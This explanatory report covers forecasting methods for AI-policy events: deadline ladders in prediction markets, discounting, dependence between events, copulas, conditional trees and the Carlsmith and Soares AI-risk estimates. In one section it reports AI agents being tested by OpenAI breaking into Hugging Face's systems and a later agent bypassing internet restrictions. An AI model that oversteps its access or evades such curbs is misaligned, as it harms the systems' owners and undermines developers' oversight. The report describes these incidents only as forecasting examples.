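Their main example was a set of contracts on whether the US would strike Iran by each of 63 deadlines in 2026. On 21 February, the contract for 28 February traded at 0.20, the one for 31 March at 0.63 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. Traders therefore gave a 75% chance of a strike that year and, if one came, a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come by 28 February. Under the elapsed-time formula, traders should have lowered the 75% to 69% if February ended without a strike, and to 32% if March did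 too.

The February contract traded near 0.6 at the end of January and had fallen to 0.07 by the day before the strike, which came on 28 February. Traders were still right to lower the price as the deadline approached, since events with a 7% probability sometimes happen. Fan and colleagues needed many ladders to find out whether prices generally carry information about dates.

They grouped 1,551 contracts on geopolitical conflicts into 338 of them. For each day, they fitted the closest curve that never falls as the deadline moves later, since a strike by February is also a strike by December. The price of the last deadline gives *π*, and dividing the curve by it gives *G*. Between deadlines, they assumed a constant daily probability. They then scored each day's curve with the logarithmic score. If the event happened, the score used the probability that the curve gave to the interval between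 deadlines in which it fell. This score splits exactly into two penalties, one for whether and one for when. If the Iran ladder had consisted of only the three contracts above, the split on 21 February would have been

$$-\ln 0.20 = -\ln 0.75 - \ln\frac{0.20}{0.75} \approx 0.29 + 1.32$$

so most of the penalty would have been for timing. The real ladder also had deadlines between 21 and 28 February, which narrowed the interval and so raised the timing penalty.

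When scored on whether events would happen, prices had a 28% lower penalty than a forecast based on how often similar events happen. Their penalty on timing was 9% lower than that of a forecast that kept the market's own *π* and spread it at a constant daily rate. The 95% interval for that 9% runs from −7% to 26%, so prices may have contained no useful information about dates beyond the constant rate. By the paper's estimate, about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, and nearly all of that came from days when traders already thought the event at least 50% likely. On days when traders gave the event less than a 20% chance, price-based forecasts of its timing were less accurate than the constant-rate forecast.

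The study also covered 208 unscheduled events that did happen. One day before the first public report, the main contract was at 0.50 or higher for 56% of the events that had a contract trading, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in a comparison group. The median price was 0.97 for talks and meetings, 0.76 for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 0.32 for both military strikes and ceasefires.

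Using the whole ladder of contracts improves near-term warnings. The price of the first contract to expire after the next seven days also includes the chance of an event between the end of that week and the contract's deadline. Estimating the seven-day chance from the full curve instead cut the average Brier score from 0.062 to 0.033. The warnings were still poor, with only about one in four correct when the threshold was set to catch half of the events.

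The 338 ladders cover 45 conflicts and come from one platform, and none concerns AI. AI laws and agreements are probably more like sanctions and talks than surprise attacks, which would make them easier to anticipate, but nobody has repeated the analysis for them.

### A ladder for AGI

Kalshi, another prediction market, lists contracts on when OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from a cryptocurrency wallet, showed these prices in April 2026:

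| Deadline | Price | Chance since the previous deadline, if no announcement by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | – |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 13% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 24% over two years |

A 24% chance over two years is 13% per year, so from 2027 onward the ladder fits a constant rate very well. If 2026 ends without an announcement, the chance of one before 2030 should fall from 44% to 34%. After a second year without one, it should fall to 24%.

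These chances are far higher than the survey's. If its 20% by 2039 builds up at a constant rate, the survey implies only about a 6% chance by the end of 2029. The estimates probably differ mainly because the two questions describe different events. The contract resolves "yes" if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, and the company can choose the definition and when to make the announcement. The survey requires a majority of an expert panel to agree that a demanding definition has been met.

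The prices are also less exact than they look. An earlier snapshot from Octagon AI, a market-analysis site, listed the contract for 2030 at $0.48 for "yes" and $0.57 for "no". Buying both would cost $1.05 and pay back exactly $1, so the prices are consistent with any probability from 43% to 48%. For the two earlier deadlines, buying both would cost only $1.01.

### Two kinds of regulatory decision

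Ladders rarely have a deadline for every week, so analysts fill the gaps by assuming a constant rate. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, tested this assumption by measuring how long events took to happen after their Polymarket contracts opened. A constant rate fitted 18 military and geopolitical events adequately. It fitted 16 regulatory decisions badly, because scheduled announcements, such as hearings, came within two days, while formal decisions took between 30 and 170 days. The average wait was 29 days. At a constant rate, half of the 16 would have come within 20 days, but half came within about four.

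For a new contract of unknown type, that single rate underestimates the chance for the first few days. If nothing happens in those days, the decision is more likely to be a formal one, and the chance for the following week should drop sharply before recovering a month or so later. It is better to find out which type of decision it is. In a larger follow-up, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), Nechepurenko found that a constant rate was adequate for 22 formal regulatory decisions analysed on their own.

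Both studies used only contracts that resolved "yes", so their rates describe when an event happens, given that it does. Applying such a rate to a licensing law that may never pass would give far too high a probability.

A price can fall as the deadline nears for reasons other than the passing of time, because traders may disagree about whether the event has already happened. Polymarket traders bet on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026, and a special-operations rescue took them there on 3 April. Traders doubted that a rescue counted, and the price fell from 0.26 that day to 0.001 on 9 April, when the contract resolved "yes".

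### Money tied up until the deadline

Another problem with long-dated prices is that traders have to wait for their money. For months in 2025, traders could pay about $0.96 for a bet that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) explains that the four-cent gap need not reflect doubt. A buyer earns about 4.2% but can't use the money for most of a year, so the price is the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait.

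The discount can badly distort the price of a contract on an unlikely event. Suppose a binding AI agreement has a 1% chance of happening within three years, and traders want a return of 4% per year. They will pay 0.99/1.04³, or $0.88, for a contract that pays $1 if there is no agreement. On Polymarket a dollar buys one "yes" and one "no" share together, so the "yes" share trades at about $0.12, which implies twelve times the true probability. Betting against the agreement at that price earns only the 4% per year that traders could get elsewhere, so they have little reason to correct it. The discount also grows with the wait, so contracts with later deadlines would imply a higher chance of an agreement even if the true chance hardly changed.

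Gebele and Matthes estimated the required return from contracts whose outcome was almost certain, and got averages between 3% and 7% per year depending on the method. Nearly certain contracts look more underpriced the longer they have to run, and correcting for the discount due to this required return removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. Some of the estimated return may reflect remaining doubt about the outcome, which would make the correction too large.

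Platforms can shrink the discount by paying interest on traders' tied-up money. Kalshi pays interest, and its nearly certain contracts trade closer to $1 than Polymarket's, though the two platforms differ in other ways. The OpenAI contracts are also far from certain in either direction, so buyers on both sides have money tied up and it is hard to say which way the price would move. An analyst who knew the required return could recover the probability of no agreement by multiplying the "no" price of $0.88 by 1.04³, which gives 99%.

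## What goes wrong when related events are treated as independent?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training, a US senator had opened an inquiry, a federal investigation of AI companies had become public, and President Trump had signed the White House accord with six of them. A forecaster who gave each of these five events a 20% chance and multiplied, which is correct only if the events are independent, would have put the chance of all five at about 1 in 3,000.

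Some of them were clearly responses to the breach. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) dates the breach to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. On 26 August it released a report on the breach, in which it promised stricter limits on network access, more isolated tests and closer monitoring. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Hawley's inquiry in September was also about the breach.

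Other events only look like responses to the breach. An official confirmed the federal investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, takes effect in January 2027, but the breach can't have caused it. The state had finalised the law by April 2026, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

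It is harder to tell how OpenAI's training pauses relate to the breach. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. But on 7 August it had also warned that its next model might reach the level of cyber risk it calls critical, so the breach and the pause may both have resulted from how capable its models had become. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes that pause to a separate incident on 20 September.

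The accord came on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* places it after reports of AI agents hacking into companies, but doesn't say the reports prompted it. A connection is plausible, because the accord includes a request that companies stop their systems from hacking in unintended ways.

A forecaster who attributes everything to the breach will overestimate how often incidents lead to investigations and laws, but one who treats the events as unrelated will underestimate how often they occur together.

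### How events become linked

Two events are positively linked if one is more likely when the other happens, and negatively linked if it is less likely.

| Source of the link | Example | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| A common driver | More capable AI agents make break-ins more likely, and also laws to prevent them | Positive |
| One event causes another | The Hugging Face breach led to a Senate inquiry | Positive |
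| A shared decision-maker | The same president could sign a licensing law and negotiate an international agreement | Either |
| A shared resolution source | METR's measurements decide two questions about AI models' software skills | Positive |
| One event makes another unnecessary | A national licensing law removes the need for a state one | Negative |

A shared decision-maker can make one event more likely and another less likely. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president who announced the accord with US companies also rejected calls for cooperation with China. His support for the accord is therefore a poor reason to expect an international agreement. A new president takes office in January 2029, which could change the chances of both a law and an agreement in the last year of the three-event example.

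Questions that are resolved using the same source can have correlated answers even if the underlying events aren't correlated. For example, a change to METR's test could affect several questions at once.

Sometimes it is unclear whether one event makes another more or less likely. According to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord says that its measures could eventually become part of laws or regulations. Congress might use them as a first draft of a licensing law, or it might decide that voluntary controls are enough, in which case the accord would make such a law less likely.

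### Fast and slow progress

Each event in the three-event example has a 27.1% chance of happening by the end of 2029. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.271³, or 2.0%, and the chance of none is 0.729³, or 38.7%.

Now suppose that the pace of AI progress affects all of them. There is a 30% chance of a fast-progress world, in which each event has a 60% chance, and a 70% chance of a slower one, in which each has a 13% chance. The marginal probability of each event is the same as before:

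$$0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.7 \times 0.13 = 0.271$$

Within each world the events are still independent. The joint probabilities are therefore

$$P(\text{all three}) = 0.3 \times 0.60^3 + 0.7 \times 0.13^3 \approx 0.066$$

$$P(\text{none}) = 0.3 \times 0.40^3 + 0.7 \times 0.87^3 \approx 0.480$$

| Events by the end of 2029 | If independent | With two possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 48.0% |
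| Exactly one | 43.2% | 29.3% |
| Exactly two | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| All three | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Expected number | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The chance of all three events happening more than triples, and the chance of none happening rises by nine percentage points. Both increases are offset almost entirely by a fall in the chance of exactly one event. The expected number of events doesn't change, because it is always the sum of the marginal probabilities.

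The events also become evidence about each other. Learning that a major incident had occurred would raise the probability that progress is fast from 30% to 66%, and so raise the probability of a licensing law from 27.1% to 44%, even though incidents don't cause laws in this model.

In reality they might, and then the events would remain linked within each world. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) shows how much this link can matter. It groups survey respondents by one variable and assumes that their answers to two other questions are unrelated within each group. On that assumption, 21.2% of people should have given a particular pair of answers, but 28.0% did. If an incident would push Congress to act, the chance of all three events is probably higher than 6.6%.

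### Limits on the joint probability

The marginal probabilities alone set some limits on the chance that all three events happen and the chance that none does. Imagine 1,000 ways the three years could go, with each event happening in 271 of them. At one extreme, the events always happen together, so all three happen in 271 futures (27.1%) and none happens in the other 729 (72.9%). At the other extreme, no two events happen in the same future, so 813 futures contain exactly one event, 187 (18.7%) contain none, and no future contains all three.

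For *n* events with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the general limits are

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum p_i-(n-1)\right) \le P(\text{all}) \le \min p_i$$

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\sum p_i\right) \le P(\text{none}) \le 1-\max p_i$$

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that equivalent limits hold when the probabilities are conditional.

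The bounds are safe but often too wide to be useful. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on AI systems built from several components, gives the example of four components that each work 75% of the time. If they were independent, all four would work together 32% of the time, but without that assumption the guaranteed minimum is zero. In the paper's own measurements, data on how the components performed together raised the guaranteed minimum to 41%, compared with 25% from data on pairs alone. Engineers can collect such data by running a system many times, which forecasters cannot do with the years from 2027 to 2029.

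When analysts can't defend any assumption about how events are linked, they can report the full range of possible results. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) treats the joint probabilities as unknown and calculates every result consistent with the marginals. In the three-event example, an analyst could report a 6.6% chance of all three events under the two-world assumption and add that the marginals alone are consistent with anything from 0 to 27.1%. If the analyst reported only 2.0%, readers would not see that the figure assumes independence.

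### Which decisions depend on the joint probability

A company deciding whether to prepare for a licensing law needs only the marginal probability of that law. Marginal probabilities are also enough to calculate the expected value of a sum. If an insurer pays $100 million for each of the three events that happens, its expected payout is about $81 million whether or not the events are independent.

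The reserve the insurer needs does depend on whether the events are independent. Suppose it wants to be at least 95% sure of covering all its claims. If the events are independent, $200 million is enough, because the chance of three claims is only 2.0%. With two possible worlds, that chance is 6.6%, so the insurer needs $300 million. Banks and insurers call this kind of figure value-at-risk, and *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) notes that assumptions about dependence affect it significantly.

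The joint probability also matters to anyone who can cope with one event but not several. A small regulator might have enough staff to investigate a major incident or write the rules for a new law, but not both. The chance of at least two of the three events is 18.1% if they are independent and 22.7% with two possible worlds. A company that plans to wait for an incident before preparing for a law should use the law's conditional probability of 44% once the incident happens.

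### Long chains of conditions

Some forecasts require a whole series of things to happen. An analyst can estimate such a chain one step at a time, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. In the two-world example, the chance of an incident is 27.1%. Given an incident, the chance of a law is 44.2%. Given both, a fast-progress world is 90% likely and the chance of an agreement is 55.4%. Multiplying these gives

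$$0.271 \times 0.442 \times 0.554 \approx 0.066$$

which matches the earlier result. Multiplying the marginal probabilities instead gives 2.0%, less than a third of the correct answer. (For a chain with negative links, multiplying marginals gives an answer that is too high.)

The method is valid, but the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose a forecaster knows that each event should raise her estimate for the next, but raises it only half as much as she should. She would use about 36% for the law and 41% for the agreement, and get a 4.0% probability that all three events happen.

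Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that people make this mistake routinely. Its main example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, for a combined chance of at most 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

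Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. The implied 25% is harder to defend, because a candidate who has already passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than forecasters thought, which should raise his chances in the remaining ones.

Arbital also describes errors that can occur even when the stages are independent. People tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of only 11%. Forecasters may also forget that an outcome can happen without some of the listed steps.

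### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

The best-known dispute about this method in AI forecasting concerns Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. The estimate is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave his own quick figures for the same six steps.

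| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
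| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

Carlsmith warned that his figures were unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals ranging from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

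Soares objects that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. He argues that if the first few steps did happen, some underlying force would probably make the later ones likely too, so their conditional probabilities should be very high.

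Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had already worked out the longer version and tried to keep the two consistent.

Carlsmith also rewrote the argument in terms of survival, but Soares points out that the new version lets humanity survive if any one of several things goes well. Soares suggests a chain in which survival instead requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions aren't met. His own six premises have the same weakness, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of them are false,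 and he says that his 5% is therefore a lower bound.

Carlsmith argues that some outcomes do need several separate things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. If a common factor links the steps, he thinks the forecaster should make that factor a premise. For Silver's forecast, the premise could have been that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. For AI, he suggests the speed of the transition to advanced AI or the general competence of institutions. But he doubts that every step is strongly linked, because the difficulty of making AI safe seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives.

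The blogger jefftk also defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Critics had attacked his step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, would lead to their revival. He replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and that listing the steps keeps people from overlooking ways a plan could fail. Businesses use the same approach to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the figure directly. Businesses can measure each step, though, which nobody can do for Carlsmith's premises. As jefftk points out, critics cited only two supposed failures, Silver's forecast and his own cryonics estimate, so it would take many more examples to show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

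Listing alternative routes to an outcome can cause the opposite error, overestimating its probability, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. If ten routes to a catastrophe each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 65%. If all ten depend on the same underlying condition, it could be as low as 10%.

Small errors in the conditional probabilities could change Carlsmith's estimate considerably. Adding ten percentage points to each of his third, fourth and fifth premises would raise it from 5.1% to 9.3%. But errors of that size don't explain most of his disagreement with Soares, who estimated 77% with three steps and 69% with six. Doubling the number of steps lowered Soares's estimate by only eight points, and he and Carlsmith are 64 points apart on the same six steps. Most of that gap comes from their different beliefs about AI,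 especially about how hard it will be to make safe and whether people could stop a dangerous system in time.

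## How can one model hold several events that depend on each other?

When events depend on each other, an analyst can't just multiply their separate probabilities and needs a model that gives a probability to every combination of outcomes. Three yes-or-no events have eight combinations. There are four common ways to build such a model, and all of them can keep the probability of each event in the three-event example at or very near 27.1% by the end of 2029. They differ in what experts must estimate and in which links between events they can represent.

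### Scenario mixtures

The calculation with a fast and a slower world is a small scenario mixture. Experts give a probability to each scenario and to every event within each scenario. Two scenarios and three events require seven numbers. A program then picks a scenario at random according to its probability and decides separately whether each event happens, using that scenario's figures. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times and counts how often each combination comes up. With that many runs, the random error in the 6.6% chance of all three events is under 0.2 percentage points, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the experts' numbers.

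A mixture captures only the dependence that comes from events sharing a scenario, so it misses any direct effect of an incident on Congress. The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the scenarios. Suppose the fast world has a 10% chance instead of 30%, and each event has a 90% chance in it and a 20.1% chance otherwise. Each event still has a 27.1% chance overall, and the chance of a law given an incident is 43%, almost the same as before. But the chance of all three events rises from 6.6% to 8.0%.

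### Conditional trees and Bayesian networks

A conditional tree takes the events in order and splits at each one. In the three-event example, the chance of an incident is 27.1%. The chance of a law is 44.2% if there is an incident and 20.7% if there isn't. The chance of an agreement is 55.4% after both, 35.4% after only one, and 16.9% after neither. These figures reproduce the two-world results. A program simulates the incident, looks up the matching chance of a law, simulates the law, and then does the same for the agreement.

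The number of branches doubles with every event, so a full tree for ten events would need 1,023 probabilities. A Bayesian network needs fewer because it leaves out some links. If the agreement depends on the law but has no direct link to the incident, five probabilities are enough for three events. But if the two-world account is right, leaving out that link lowers the estimated probability of all three events from 6.6% to 5.3%. The analyst has to choose which links to leave out before seeing any data that could show the choice was wrong.

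McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested how well experts can supply the parts of such a tree. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100. They then named earlier events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

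Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose a shortlist, and the same eight then spent around 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts answered random selections of questions from the shortlist.

The study ranked questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast. An event that would change her forecast greatly still scores low if she thinks it will almost certainly not happen. McCaslin and colleagues report this value as a percentage of the maximum, which they interpret as the share of uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove.

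The logarithmic score gives one way to calculate such a share. In the two-world example, a forecaster who gives the law 27.1% expects a penalty of 0.584. If she first learned whether an incident will happen, she would say either 44.2% or 20.7%, and her expected penalty would fall to 0.558. Learning this would therefore remove 4.5% of her uncertainty about the law.

The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with 10 popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. According to the superforecasters, nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the platform questions. The most informative interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the most informative platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative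 as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference. Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions. Most of them had already passed a filter that used forecasts from the same eight people, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. The people who wrote the platform questions also weren't trying to find early signs of extinction.

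Experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would be informative. Learning whether the world had a highly capable and aligned AI system by 2070 would remove about 15% of the experts' uncertainty, but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. (A system is aligned, roughly, if it reliably does what its developers intend.) With so few respondents, McCaslin and colleagues can't rule out that such differences are noise. Some averages also depended heavily on one person's strong opinion.

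A more basic limit is that the measure shows how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody knows whether those changes would make their forecasts more accurate. Many respondents also struggled at first to give conditional forecasts that were consistent with their other answers. Suppose someone gives extinction a 1% chance, a warning event a 20% chance, and extinction after that event a 10% chance. The last two imply at least a 2% chance of extinction, which contradicts the first. The survey software detected such answers and prompted respondents to correct them. The earliest questions resolve around 2030, when researchers could ask the participants for new extinction forecasts and check whether the forecasts had changed as predicted.

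### A common factor

A third construction replaces the separate scenarios with a continuous scale. Let *z* stand for the pace of AI progress, where 0 is the expected pace and 1 is one standard deviation faster. The model gives every event a hidden score, made up partly of *z* and partly of random influences that affect only that event. An event happens if its score passes a threshold, which the analyst sets so that the overall probability is *p*. At a given pace, the chance is

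$$P(\text{event} \mid z) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)+\sqrt{\rho}\,z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ρ is the correlation between any two events' hidden scores. Statisticians call this model a one-factor Gaussian copula. A copula combines the events' separate probabilities into a joint one without changing the separate probabilities.

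With *p* = 27.1% and ρ = 0.4, each event has about a 5% chance if *z* is −1, 22% if it is 0, and 51% if it is 1. Averaging over all values of *z* gives 27.1%. A program draws a value of *z*, calculates the three events' chances, and then decides each event separately. The chance that all three happen is 6.8% and the chance that none happens is 48.3%, both very close to the two-world results.

The model needs only one number, ρ, beyond the marginal probabilities, however many events there are. Few experts could estimate ρ directly, but an analyst can ask them for the probability of a law given an incident and then find the ρ that reproduces their answer. An answer of 44.2% requires a ρ of about 0.39.

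The correlation between yes-or-no outcomes underestimates ρ, because two hidden scores can be close together while one just passes its threshold and the other just misses, which is recorded as a "yes" and a "no". When ρ is 0.4, the outcomes of two events that each have a 27.1% chance have a correlation of only 0.24. An analyst who measured 0.24 in past data and entered it as ρ would put the chance of a law given an incident at 37% instead of 45%.

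The Gaussian copula can also badly understate the chance that several rare events happen together. Suppose three events each have a 1% chance. With ρ still at 0.4, the copula gives an 8.7% chance of a second event given the first, and about a 1 in 5,800 chance of all three. Now suppose instead that a severe crisis has a 1% chance, and that each event has a 50% chance in a crisis and about a 0.5% chance otherwise. Each event still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of a second given the first is 25%, and the chance of all three is 1 in 800.

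In the copula, an extreme score for one event often comes from influences that affect only that event, so it is weak evidence about the others. For any ρ below 1, the chance of a second event given the first shrinks towards zero as the events become rarer, whereas including a shared crisis in the model keeps that chance high. An insurer worried about simultaneous disasters should therefore model the crisis explicitly, even if the copula describes more common events well.

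### Events that change each other's hazard rates

The models so far leave out the timing of events. An incident in December 2029 can't have caused a law passed in 2027, but a table of yes-or-no outcomes doesn't record which came first. An event-time simulation goes through the window year by year, and when one event happens, it can change the hazard rate of another.

Suppose the chance of an incident is 10% per year. The chance of a law is 8% per year before any incident and 30% per year from the year after one. In each simulated future, the program decides whether an incident and a law happen in 2027, updates the rates, and moves on to 2028. By the end of 2029, the chance of a law depends on when the incident comes:

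| Incident | Probability | Chance of a law by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | 10% | 55% |
| In 2028 | 9% | 41% |
| In 2029 | 8.1% | 22% |
| None | 72.9% | 22% |
| All cases | 100% | 27.1% |

The law's starting rate has to be 8%, because the original 10% was an average that already included worlds where an incident came first. An analyst who kept the rate at 10% and added the jump to 30% would overestimate the chance of a law at 31.4%.

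Experts have to estimate how much each event would change the rate of another, and for how long, with hardly any precedents to guide them. The simulation above also leaves out common drivers, which affect several events at once. A program can include both direct effects and common drivers by first drawing a fast or slow world and then using different hazard rates in each, but the analyst must divide the observed link between the two without double-counting.

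The table compares the results for the incident and the law:

| Model | Law, given an incident | Law, given no incident | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.3% |
| Two worlds | 44.2% | 20.7% | 12.0% |
| Common factor, ρ = 0.4 | 44.8% | 20.5% | 12.1% |
| Incident raises the law's hazard rate | 40.4% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

For this pair, assuming the events are independent is a much bigger error than choosing the wrong kind of dependence. The kind of dependence matters more for rare events, large groups of events, and anything that depends on timing.

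### Asking experts about dependence

People find it hard to judge a correlation directly, so it is better to ask about cases. For an incident A and a law B, the analyst asks for the chance of B if A happens and if it doesn't, and checks the answers against the chance of B alone:

$$P(B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) + P(\text{not }A)\,P(B \mid \text{not }A)$$

In the two-world case this gives 0.271 × 44.2% + 0.729 × 20.7% = 27.1%, as it should. An expert might easily raise her estimate to 44% for a world with an incident but leave it at 27% for a world without one. If an incident makes a law more likely, the absence of one has to make it less likely. Her answers would imply a 31.6% overall chance of a law, which contradicts her original 27%, so she would have to revise at least one of her figures.

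Counts make the consequences of her corrected answers easier to see. Out of 1,000 futures, about 120 would have both events, 151 only an incident, 151 only a law and 578 neither. The analyst can show her these numbers and ask whether they look right. The analyst can also ask for the chance of an incident given a law. It must equal the chance of a law given an incident, 44%, because the two events have the same marginal probability here. An expert who thinks only about incidents causing laws may give a much lower answer.

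Conditional probabilities for pairs of events don't determine the chance that three or more events all happen. The two versions of the scenario mixture have nearly the same conditional probability for every pair, yet one gives a 6.6% chance of all three events and the other 8.0%. The analyst should therefore also ask for the chance of an agreement given both an incident and a law.

### Dependence created by pooling

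A pooled forecast can contain dependence between events that no forecaster believes in. Suppose ten people forecast the three events, and all assume the events are independent. Three people give each event a 60% chance and seven give each a 13% chance. Averaging their forecasts for every combination of outcomes gives exactly the two-world results, including the 6.6% chance of all three events. In the pooled forecast, an incident raises the chance of a law to 44%, even though every forecaster assumes it makes no difference.

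This makes sense if the ten disagree about something that affects all three events, such as the pace of AI progress. An incident is then evidence that the three people with high estimates are right, and anyone relying on the group should give them more weight. But the arithmetic is the same if the ten disagree only because three of them misread the resolution criteria. In that case the dependence comes from the survey and should not go into the model.

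Averaging the forecasters' probabilities for each event and then multiplying the averages gives 2.0% for all three events, but this discards the information in the forecasters' disagreement. Taking the geometric mean of their joint probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100%, keeps the events independent. Each event then has a 23% chance, and all three together have a 1.2% chance. An analyst who pools forecasts of several events therefore has to choose a rule for the whole set of combinations, because a rule that seems reasonable for one event may have unintended effects when applied to several.

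### The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

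The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get an unconditional probability, an analyst also needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance that the milestone arrives in 2027 despite one. The analyst can then combine these two numbers with the forecast, using the formula for the incident and the law.

The chance of a slowdown is clearly not zero. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks but continue smaller-scale research. A forecaster has to decide whether a delay like this at one company counts as a substantial slowdown.

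Rapid progress may also make a slowdown more likely. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible. One reason it gives is that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. It also says that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone, which makes a slowdown less likely.

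An invented example shows how this feedback affects the forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance that by mid-2027 AI systems do most of the routine work in AI research. If they do, the chance of a slowdown is 40%, and otherwise it is 10%. The chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of the year is then:

| By mid-2027 | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do most routine research | 80% | 20% |
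| They do not | 30% | 5% |

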